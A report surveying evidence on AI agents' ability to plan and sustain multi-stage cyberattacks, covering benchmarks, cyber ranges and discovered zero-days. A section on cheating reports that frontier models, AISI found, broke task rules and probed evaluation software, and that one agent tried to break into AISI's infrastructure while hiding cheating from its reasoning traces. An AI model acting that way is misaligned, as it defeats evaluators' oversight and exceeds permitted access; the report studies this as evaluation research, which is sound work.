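The estimates seem to add about five percentage points beyond what the tree provides, but that figure is rough. It is inflated because the team chose the setting that scored best on these same cases, but it also leaves out part of the estimates' value because the version without avoidance still used them for other decisions. More backtracking went with better results only up to a point. The agent that backtracked most completed fewer steps than the one that backtracked a third of the time.

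On the 13 practice machines, the agent's behaviour changed as expected from the diagnosis. The new system explored 7.8 branches per machine, compared with 3.2 for the original PentestGPT, and switched branches after 5.1 steps rather than 12.4. It made 2.6 successful switches per machine, up from 0.4.

On one of these machines, the original system had made 47 failed attempts to recover passwords. The new system also began with the passwords, but after repeated failures its difficulty estimate prompted it to stop and look for other ways past the login page. It still needed its reference material, which explained the clue that the original system had overlooked, to know what to try instead.

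PentestGPT v2 failed on only one of the 13 machines, whose entry point was a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The system found the service, made three unsuccessful attempts and dropped the path, as its rules required. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates can't distinguish a difficult path from one that needs a new idea, because both produce repeated failures and little evidence. The aid therefore helps more with looping than with generic tactics. It makes the agent leave a failing approach sooner, but the next approach still comes from what the model or its library already contains.

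Published solutions exist for all 13 machines, so the models may have recalled some of them. In a live contest in mid-2025, on machines whose solutions were not yet public, PentestGPT v2 took control of 10 of 13, including all eight rated easy or medium but neither of the two in the top difficulty category. When Li and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ten machines from 2026, it gained full control of none. The two tests used different models and machines, so they don't show how much the planner's benefit depends on familiar targets.

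### Letting the model choose larger actions

Another remedy is to have software write the low-level commands. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested Incalmo, a toolkit that lets the model choose a high-level action, such as scanning or moving to another machine, and then translates it into commands.

The team tested six models on ten simulated networks with known vulnerabilities and no active defences. Most of the networks had between 25 and 50 hosts. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single file stolen by Claude Sonnet 3.5. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. These counts cover the models as a group, so they don't show how often any one model succeeded.

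The problem appears to be execution. The same models went from almost complete failure to frequent success when software wrote their commands, which would not have been enough if they had been unable to plan at all. But the Incalmo toolkit also takes over some of the remembering and planning. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) describes one service that tracks what the agent knows about the network and another that uses a graph of possible attacks to guide exploration.

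A menu of large actions also makes choosing easier, because an agent that doesn't type the commands can't spend twenty turns varying their options. Anthropic notes that the team built some of the tooling with these scenarios in mind, so the menu probably contained the moves the networks required. On such a network, a standard move is usually the right one. The experiment shows that models of that period could arrange known moves into a long attack when software handled the details, but it doesn't test whether they could think of a move that wasn't on the menu.

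Incalmo greatly improved results on large networks, but the structured tools in PentestGPT v2 did not improve results on GOAD. GPT-5.2, a newer model, may have made too few command errors for better tools to matter, while the older models in the Incalmo study made many. Another possible explanation is that the tools in PentestGPT v2 still left the model to combine individual operations, whereas one Incalmo action can cover several. Separating these explanations would require running both kinds of tool with the same model on the same network.

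### Adding one aid at a time

Huang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different aids. They added five aids separately to each of three existing agents, all running on GPT-4. They tested the agents on practice machines and scored them by the share of subtasks completed.

| | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added aid | 25.9% | 41.2% | 52.1% |
| Memory of earlier results | +12.3 | +13.7 | +4.2 |
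| Messages between the agent's parts | +15.6 | +16.2 | +11.8 |
| A check against needless actions | +14.1 | +12.9 | +6.6 |
| Plans that change after a failure | +27.1 | +11.0 | +20.3 |
| Monitoring of live network changes | +5.0 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

The study reports that flexible planning helped two of the agents far more than memory did, but the sizes of the gains are weak evidence about which aid matters most. For each of the three agents, the starting score and the five gains add up to exactly 100%. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that three times, since the aids overlap and some subtasks might remain unsolved even with all of them. The study lists 100% as each agent's maximum without explaining why the gains should sum to it. It is also odd that PenHeal gained 20.3 points from a planning aid, since the researchers had already rated it high for planning.

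The study's comparison of failures doesn't depend on those sums. The researchers list getting stuck in a loop as a reason for 50% of AutoAttacker's failures and none of PentestGPT's or PenHeal's. All three agents ran on GPT-4, so the scaffold must have had a large influence on whether the model looped. Huang and colleagues attribute 68% of looping and repetition to instructions with no stopping condition, 22% to parts of the agent that didn't share information, and 10% to a bias toward repeating safe steps.

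Huang and colleagues also recorded no loops for Gemini 2.0 Flash, although Google DeepMind had reported loops in an experimental version of the same model. But in their set-up, a person relayed instructions and results and could intervene when the model stalled, and may have ended some loops before they were counted.

### Does better memory stop repetition?

Two papers from September 2026 appear to disagree about whether memory helps. In *Staying on the Attack Path*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute a large improvement to structured memory, but Lovelace and colleagues added a memory layer to two agents and saw no benefit in either.

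One team built Intentest, which stores each verified fact about a target in a graph and lets the agent pursue a new line of attack only if it follows from facts already there. They compared it with five other systems on 34 web challenges from past competitions. Every system ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro and had at most 40 rounds per challenge. Intentest solved 30 challenges (88.2%), and VulnBot, the best of the others, solved 15 (44.1%). Of the 12 hard challenges, Intentest solved nine and VulnBot solved three.

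VulnBot's failed runs clearly showed a 2026 model using generic tactics. The agent started with the same scanners on every target and tried the same kind of database attack wherever it saw an input, without checking whether the attack was possible. It also repeated stages it had already completed. In other runs, it lost track of which machine it was working on or overlooked a flag in the middle of a long output. Wang and colleagues trace these failures to fixed procedures and unreliable memory, but don't report how many runs had each failure.

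The evidence for the graph is indirect because Intentest was never tested without it. The rest of the system depends on the graph, so the experiment instead removed the component that recommends next steps from records of past attacks. Intentest then solved exactly the same challenges but needed an average of 11 rounds per success instead of 7. On hard challenges, the average rose from 9.4 to 18.3. Good recommendations helped the agent leave failing attacks sooner, but it could also recover without them. In one run without recommendations, it kept adjusting an attack that a filter reliably blocked, but eventually abandoned it and found another way in.

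The argument for the graph therefore depends on the comparison with VulnBot, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that VulnBot also differs from Intentest in its organisation and tools. VulnBot divides every attack into three preset phases. This design may explain some of its rigidity, since the same model solved twice as many challenges inside Intentest.

Lovelace and colleagues tested a memory layer that kept notes on the parts of a target the agent had explored and let the planner consult them. Their agents left little room for improvement, however. The newer agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three practice machines in every trial, with or without the notes. The team tested the notes in the older agent, running Kimi K2.5, on only one machine, which that agent already solved every time. On that machine, the notes nearly tripled the model's reasoning time per cycle, from 99 to 287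 seconds.

The researchers point out that the newer agent never repeated a task with the same objective on these machines, so there was no forgetting for the notes to correct. Both agents also already kept a structured record of their work, so the experiment tested the effect of adding a second memory. Wang and colleagues instead compared a system that had a structured record with others that mostly relied on plain text or the transcript. The two results are compatible, since a reliable record may help an agent that has none, while a duplicate may only slow an agent down.

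The teams disagree more about what still goes wrong. Lovelace and colleagues argue that their agents had the necessary evidence but failed to commit to an attack based on it. Their support for this includes three runs in which the older agent stalled, on two machines where they never tried the notes. In each run, the agent found something that pointed towards a solution but didn't use it. In one of them, however, it also repeated earlier analyses at least three times as though they had never happened. The notes could have addressed that repetition, though they might not have rescued the run, because it ended in a misreading.

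The three exploratory runs with Claude Opus 5 are better evidence for a failure to commit. The agent's record was intact, and it never repeated a task with the same objective. Yet it returned to the same two parts of the target 20 to 25 times per run, each time with a slightly different question. A list of explored areas might not have stopped this, because the agent already knew it had been there. The team suggests running the same target with the notes switched on, which would test this directly.

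### When a low limit looks like poor strategy

Extra budget is the simplest remedy, and it can also show whether there was a strategic problem. Suppose two agents each try variants of an attack on a login page. The first would abandon the attack after 35 failures, look elsewhere and reach the goal at command 70. The second would never abandon it. If the limit is 30 commands, the evaluator sees 30 failed variants from each and may conclude that both agents loop. With 100 commands, the second agent produces 70 more variants, while the first solves the task, which shows that it can change its approach, though slowly.

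Wang and colleagues' round counts show that a limit can affect systems differently. One of their baselines, Pentest-R1, failed on 22 challenges and used all 40 rounds on each, so those runs don't show how many it would have solved by round 80. Claude Code solved none of the hard challenges and stopped after an average of 20.5 rounds. Its prompt allowed it to give up on a challenge that seemed unsolvable. A higher limit alone would not have helped it, because it wasn't using all the rounds it had.

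VulnBot's 19 failed runs lasted 32.8 rounds on average, which doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the agent chose to end most of them. The average would also be about 32.8 if 11 runs had reached the round limit and the other eight had stopped at round 23. An evaluator needs to know how many runs hit the limit and what the agent was doing when they did.

A limit can also stop an agent that has chosen a good approach. PentestGPT v2 identified the attack it needed for the fifth GOAD host but ran out of tokens before completing it. Someone who saw only its score of four out of five might have blamed poor planning. In an early version of Lovelace and colleagues' system, the component that carried out tasks spent some of its turns consulting the notes and hit a tight limit one step short of full control of a machine. The team then restricted the notes to the planner.

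### What the extra budget buys

One way for an agent to use a larger budget is to reason longer before each action. When Deng and colleagues switched on extended reasoning in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scores on the XBOW web tasks rose by 3 to 10 percentage points across the five systems they compared. On GOAD, it added at most one host. The four older systems still never got past two hosts, while PentestGPT v2 reached three without extended reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore helped, but it didn't replace a way of managing the whole attack.

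How PentestGPT v2 used its model calls seems to have mattered more than how many it made. On GOAD, it made 18% more calls than the older systems averaged and compromised twice as many hosts as the best of them. That increase in calls is too small to convincingly explain the whole gain. On the web tasks, it made 23% fewer calls and still scored higher. Li and colleagues' study also suggests that a larger budget is not enough by itself, since agents had 20 million tokens per run and often used them to repeat local attempts.

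Longer runs can also make a model's decisions less accurate. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50 clear instructions from a network attack, after filling part of the context window with realistic output from earlier work. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But an agent that uses a larger budget to extend a single transcript may choose its later steps less accurately than its earlier ones.

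An agent that gets stuck in loops may do better with several fresh starts than with one long run. Suppose it picks one of five approaches at random, only one of them works, and it never switches. A single run of 300 commands then has a 20% chance of success. Five separate runs of 60 commands have a 1 − 0.8^5 = 67% chance that at least one succeeds, if 60 commands are enough to finish the attack. An attack on a large network may need more, and every fresh start discards what the agent has learned about the target. An evaluator who reports only the total number of tokens would treat the two setups as equal.

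The Claude Opus 5 runs suggest that a larger budget may not help an agent with a persistent planning problem. Each run used all 60 of its allowed planning decisions, but only four of the roughly 170 tasks in the final records were attempts at exploitation. At that rate, doubling the budget would mainly have led to more surveying, although the runs can't show what the agent would have done beyond the limit.

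## How far do models get in multi-stage attacks with a planted route?

In most tests of long attacks, the designers build a network whose weaknesses form a chain, so that exploiting one gives access to the next. This planted route guarantees that the goal can be reached. The agent has to find each weakness, keep track of the passwords and access it has gained, move between machines and recover from failed attempts, but it doesn't have to invent a path. The test therefore measures an agent's ability to keep a plan going over many stages much more than its originality. As on the networks used to test Incalmo, a standard move is often the right one, but looping can still keep an agent from reaching the later stages.

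In 2025, no model finished a particular planted route that involved three flaws. By mid-2026, several models had finished a 32-step route, though none did so on every attempt.

### The chain that no model finished

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) tested 18 models on PACEbench, a set of attacks. Most of the tasks involved a single machine with one publicly known flaw. The hardest was a chain of three flaws across two connected networks, where the agent had to break into the first network and pivot, using its access there to attack the second. Each model had five attempts of up to 150 steps. The prompt told the agent to say when it was stuck, analyse why and propose a different strategy.

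No model completed the full attack chain. Qwen-3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could complete the opening stages, such as getting into the first machine, but stalled at the pivot. The lab reports that agents often failed to use what they had learned from the first break-in, or lost track of the overall goal. It doesn't give counts for either problem, and the finding comes from only one chain.

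Agents also got stuck on machines that had no exploitable flaw. In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise CTFs for a "presumption of guilt", because the agent knows that its target is vulnerable. Some PACEbench tasks add fully patched copies of ordinary web applications, so the agent can't assume that every target has a flaw. Some models that could exploit a vulnerable machine when it was the only target failed when it was placed beside two patched ones, and the paper reports that many agents struggled to tell which machine was vulnerable.

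A harder version had four vulnerable machines and the same two secure ones, and a control version left out the secure ones. No model completed either, so the secure machines can't have been the only obstacle. Nearly every model had failed to exploit one of the four flaws even when it was tested on its own with a written solution in the prompt. If a model had to exploit all four, that flaw alone could explain both results. The evidence that agents waste effort on secure machines therefore comes mainly from the easier version with one vulnerable machine.

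The lab also argues that models rarely correct themselves. On a separate set of CTFs, 83 of 90 successes came on the agent's first flag submission of the three allowed. After a wrong answer, agents tended to drop the approach or repeat the same flawed process. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent can try and abandon several approaches before it submits a flag.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Again, none finished the full chain. The update is reasonable evidence that models still could not finish it, but poor evidence of why. Its explanation of the failures repeats the July text almost word for word, so it adds little independent evidence. The results are also inconsistent, since no model is reported in the text as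 getting past a properly configured web firewall, but three are listed in the table with a third of the available points for doing so.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built longer routes and gave models far more room to attempt them. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved from public CTFs to its own ranges because CTFs were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems. Its corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections of a network. The Decoder describes nine milestones along the range's 32 steps.

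In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected the models to get further with more.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved after further training. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs.

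| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Runs finished (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |

The average for GPT-5.5 comes from a chart that The Decoder reproduced. The model's first result was slightly lower, at 2 finished runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

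The first Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs. Three runs reached the final step, 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, not much further than Opus 4.6. The newer model's advantage came largely from the runs it completed.

If every step were equally hard and a run ended at the first step the agent couldn't pass, an agent that finished all 32 steps in 30% of its runs would have to pass each step with a probability of 96.3% (0.963^32 ≈ 0.30). Its unfinished runs would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview's unfinished runs lasted about 18, which suggests that the steps that stopped it came mostly in the later part of the route. But there were only seven unfinished runs, so the difference could be chance.

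Under the same assumption, a model needs a 98.4% chance of success at each step to finish 60% of the time. A fairly small improvement in reliability can therefore double the number of finished runs, without any change in how the model plans. Also, with only ten runs per version, two equally good versions that each have a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more finished runs about a quarter of the time.

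The stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. The first Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections made up of ordinary IT systems and didn't finish, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the simulation in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before.

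These models did much better on single tasks than on whole routes. AISI has six self-contained tasks that it estimates would each take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens per task, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. But it finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, even with 100 million tokens per run. This suggests that linking the stages is harder than completing any one of them, although The Last Ones may also require skills that the six tasks don't test.

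Four publicly released closed-weight models had finished The Last Ones by July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The best two finished 6 and 7 of 10 runs, and the leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the range, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. Models that usually come within a few steps of full takeover can sustain a long attack of this kind, so the Shanghai lab's 2025 conclusion no longer describes the strongest models.

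### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models show what people can do without the developer's permission or supervision, because anyone can download and run them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best one tested was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on AISI's short, single-skill tasks, but matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, on the ranges. DeepSeek V4-Pro similarly equalled Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones.

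Both models therefore lagged further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, which may have lowered their scores slightly.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, got further and finished one run in ten. It averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, but well below the 28.5 of the leading models at the time.

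A low success rate matters less when attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about 70 DeepSeek runs cost as much as one Opus run. The extra runs would add little, though, if they all failed at the same step.

### Scenarios with more than one branch

The Last Ones arranges its weaknesses in sequence. *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from the security company Irregular, describes a benchmark with more room for choice. Irregular studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what each step requires. It then builds a new network around the tree. In the fullest scenarios, the agent has to choose among several routes, some of which lead nowhere, though the designers still decide which routes exist.

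Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the solutions. Some include simulated employees, who respond to attempts at deception according to their role and security awareness. Others hide login details in a meeting recording. The benchmark records several kinds of failure, including choosing the wrong branch, making plans that reach a dead end, troubleshooting poorly and drifting away from the context. This makes it a better way to find out whether an agent lacks strategy than counting completed steps.

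In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model succeeded at least once in 9 of the 10 scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, which developed both models.

The two models were closer on Irregular's tests of individual skills:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
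|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

Success on the scenarios more than doubled, while most of the separate skills improved only a little. This may be because GPT-6 Astra is better at planning and recovering from setbacks. But small gains per step also compound over a long attack, as they do on The Last Ones, and the rise in exploitation from 85% to 100% is not negligible. Better evasion is an unlikely explanation, since that score hardly changed. Irregular published the success rates without the frequency of each kind of failure, so the planning explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

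### Missing skill or a lost plan

AISI raises the same difficulty about its own ranges. When a model stalls, its progress curve doesn't show whether it lacked the cyber skill to pass that step or could no longer sustain a long plan. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 could have either cause. The model did as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks, which suggests that planning was the problem, but the next step may require a technique that those tasks don't test.

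An agent that finishes a range even once can perform every step on the route it took. The newer Mythos Preview's four unfinished runs on The Last Ones therefore can't be due to a skill it lacks altogether. The same goes for GPT-6 Astra's failures on the nine CyScenarioBench scenarios it could solve. If each scenario counts equally, its 59% average means that it succeeded in about 66% of its runs on those nine. The failures could come from bad choices, lost information, or an attack that the model carries out correctly only some of the time. For models that have never finished, such as Opus 4.6, a missing skill is still a possible cause.

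Evaluators could test this more directly by starting GLM-5.2 at step 11, with the access and information it should have by then and an otherwise empty transcript. If it then moved on easily, something earlier in the original run, such as a forgotten password or an unhelpful plan, probably caused the stall. If it stalled again, the step itself is probably too hard for it.

Another approach is to rate the steps before any model attempts them. In Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, the designers of a scenario score each step on five skills, including reconnaissance, exploit development and avoiding detection. They score planning separately, once for the whole scenario. The total difficulty is

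planning ÷ 5 + ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1))

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps and ln is the natural logarithm. Each point represents a roughly exponential increase in difficulty, so the hardest steps dominate the total. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step operation modelled on a Russian espionage group. Its hardest step scores 3.4 and its planning scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 points to a total of 5.4.

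These scores would help explain why an agent stalls. If it completes a step that requires difficult exploitation but stops at one that requires only easy exploitation, it more likely lost its plan than lacked the skill. However, the scores describe difficulty for people, and a step that people find easy can be hard for a model. The single planning score also can't show where planning becomes difficult within the scenario.

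### Ranges without defenders

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, so an agent can use millions of tokens on failed logins and still finish. Higher completion rates therefore show only that looping exhausts the budget in fewer runs, and models may still loop in runs they complete.

A defender would change the agent's strategy, because the agent would have to weigh each further attempt against the risk of losing the access it already had. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41% to 100% of the time when unopposed, depending on the scenario, and 0% to 55% of the time when AI agents defended the networks. These figures don't separate the effect of attackers giving themselves away through repetition from the effect of defenders closing weaknesses before attackers could use them.

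RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include active defenders, and AISI said in spring 2026 that it planned to add defences to its ranges. CyScenarioBench already has monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, but Irregular's published results don't include how often those tools stopped a model. Zero Energy, a later AISI range with no planted route, had automated protection on its machines. It had no person or AI system responding to the attack, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

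## Can models find a route that nobody planted?

By December 2026, models had found routes that no test designer had planted, both in a simulated company network and in real software. Two OpenAI models reached the goal of AISI's Zero Energy range in every run they completed. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of tests on real products, one of the two found flaws that nobody had reported. It is harder to tell how original these routes were and whether the agents still wasted effort on failing approaches.

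### Four grades of novelty

A route that nobody planted may still be unoriginal. If the builders of a network forget to change a default password, an agent can find that unplanned weakness with a generic tactic. It therefore helps to separate four grades of novelty, which the box with the keypad can illustrate.

| Grade | What is new | Example with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Known technique on a new target | Only the target | Trying the owner's date of birth |
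| New combination of known techniques | How the moves fit together | Excluding digits with the display, then ordering the rest with a clue card |
| New flaw of a known kind | The weakness | Finding that this keypad returns to its factory code without a battery, as some other makers' keypads do |
| New technique | The method of attack | Being the first person ever to read a code from the warmth that fingers leave on the keys |

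The grades describe what is new about a route, not how hard it was to find. Combining ten known moves across a guarded network may take more skill than finding a new flaw in a program that nobody has examined. A route with a low grade can also do a lot of damage, as shown by the real intrusions that the ATT&CK catalogue draws on.

An evaluator also has to ask who the route is new to. An agent that independently works out a route that experts already know has reasoned as well as the first person to find it, but it hasn't given attackers anything they lacked. An agent that recalls a route from an obscure article can look original to an evaluator who hasn't read it, so the evaluator's surprise is weak evidence of novelty.

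### When the solution is already public

Li and colleagues watched models recall the solutions to old practice machines. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a less obvious version of this problem in tests built on publicly known flaws. The agent may still have to set up the software, reach the faulty code and adapt a known attack to it, but success mixes reasoning with recall, and the score doesn't separate them.

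Evaluators can estimate how much recall contributes to a score by rebuilding the test with flaws that are probably too recent for the model to have read about. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Recall may not explain the whole 61-point gap, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Somebody else had already found every flaw in the new set, so even the 39% doesn't measure discovery.

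### When the agent cheats

An agent can also reach the goal by taking a shortcut that the rules forbid. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal in a way the task shouldn't allow. Common examples were searching the internet for a solution, attacking a machine that wasn't the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

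AISI used a language model to look for cheating in traces from five models. It hadn't prompted any of them to cheat, but all five tried. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8% of runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1% (67 of 475). AISI treats these figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated.

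These are rates of attempts, so they put a rough limit on how much the detected cheating could inflate a score. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks without cheating and cheats in 13% of runs. If every attempt worked, and the model cheated only on tasks it would otherwise have failed, its score would be 53%. AISI manually reviews the transcripts behind its published results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them, though its reviewers could have missed cheating that was well hidden.

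Cheating has already made at least one measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Originality is harder to test because an attack on the evaluation software is also a route that nobody planted. AISI once misconfigured a task so that it was impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat, and it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered an alert and did no damage. The agent had no permission to go where it went, and it was persisting with a task it could never complete. Even so, it had moved beyond standard attacks on its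 target, which might have impressed an evaluator who cared only about inventive strategy.

The study of cheating also suggests that reasoning traces can be an incomplete record of a model's strategy. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes, wrote none in 87% of the cases where it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of the cases where it cheated. A measure of looping that compares an agent's stated plans could have the same problem, because the agent may not write all its plans down.

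### Real systems with nothing planted

FrontierCyber reduces the problem of published solutions by using current versions of real systems, including phones, databases and web services, and keeping their normal defences where it can. Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. It sets the system, the goal and the agent's starting position, including its tools and budget. The agent proves its success by recovering a hidden value that becomes visible only when the goal is reached, so any route within the rules counts.

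Designers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard their test is. Without a planted flaw, Irregular has to predict the difficulty from features such as how much of the code the agent can see, how closely others have examined it, and how many steps an attack would probably take. It sorts the challenges into four bands (Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite) and later compares its predictions with the models' results.

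Reviewers also give partial credit to an agent that finds a real flaw but doesn't reach the goal. To detect this, Irregular leaves markers in the system. On a phone, for instance, it installs an app with a unique name. An agent working through the phone's browser shouldn't be able to learn which other apps are installed, so if the name appears in its reasoning, it has probably got past the browser's limits. Partial credit could help settle whether agents fail in strategy or execution, because it separates agents that never found a flaw from those that found one but couldn't exploit it.

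In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reports complete solutions only. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The models' scores don't fall steadily from the Easy band to the Hard one. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular warns that any single prediction can be wrong, but here whole bands are out of order. The features that make an attack look hard to a human expert may not be the ones that stop a model. The results show that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at this kind of task, but not that it has reached a particular level of difficulty.

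The zeros for Elite challenges come from few attempts. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 solutions imply that the other three bands contain at least 195 challenges, so at most about 30 are Elite. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 30 challenges would solve none of them about a fifth of the time.

The targets are real systems, so some of the 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra left unsolved may have had no solution. An agent that kept surveying an unsolvable target and never attacked may have judged it correctly.

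The assessment doesn't give the test dates, which further weakens the comparison between the two models. Real systems change and secret flaws can become public, so Irregular's own rules call for comparing models on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. Irregular used the same version for both, but if GPT-6 Astra ran later, it could have benefited from newly published flaws, though only if it had some way to learn of them. This seems unlikely to explain the rise from 34 solutions to 86.

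### The flaws that GPT-6 Astra found

Some FrontierCyber challenges use old software with known flaws, so solving one doesn't always mean discovering a new flaw. But GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited several zero-days (flaws the product's maker doesn't yet know about) that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Irregular describes three in general terms and is reporting all the zero-days to the affected parties.

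One flaw was in a widely used open-source database and was present in the latest release at the time. The model found a way to corrupt the program's memory and used it to run its own code with the same rights as the database server.

The model found another memory flaw in the part of a common browser that runs scripts from web pages. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines such code. On an ordinary computer, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox, so the model completed only part of a realistic attack.

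The last flaw, on an up-to-date phone, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them, which should have required a separate permission. The model took apart the relevant system components, tested its attack on databases of its own, and used it on the target message only after confirming that it worked.

All three flaws the model found are new examples of long-known types, in which a program mishandles memory or fails to check permissions. An earlier FrontierCyber run also reached the second grade, when a model that Irregular doesn't name chained several flaws on a phone to gain access to private information.

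Irregular describes models tailoring their tactics to the phones instead of using generic ones. In one challenge, the models surveyed the components that might give them the access they needed, narrowed these to a few candidates, and then examined the code of each, as a human tester would. In another challenge, where the only way in was an incoming message, a model tried to use the message to activate the phone's voice assistant. Irregular doesn't report that this worked, but the idea came from the particular target.

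These are selected examples, and Irregular doesn't count the runs in which an agent searched badly. It reports that, at the same price per token, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the newer model used fewer tokens per success. Less repetition could explain this, but so could better knowledge or fewer mistyped commands.

### A network built to resist attack

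Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities didn't extend to fully hardened targets, which have all their defences in place. AISI then tested the same model and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a network it had designed to be hard to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the network as having stronger security than The Last Ones.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal.

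The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security, its network has three separately managed parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and administrators work from a dedicated computer. The agent starts on a machine connected to the network but has no network account. To succeed, it must recover the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research part. That hash would give it control of the Windows machines there.

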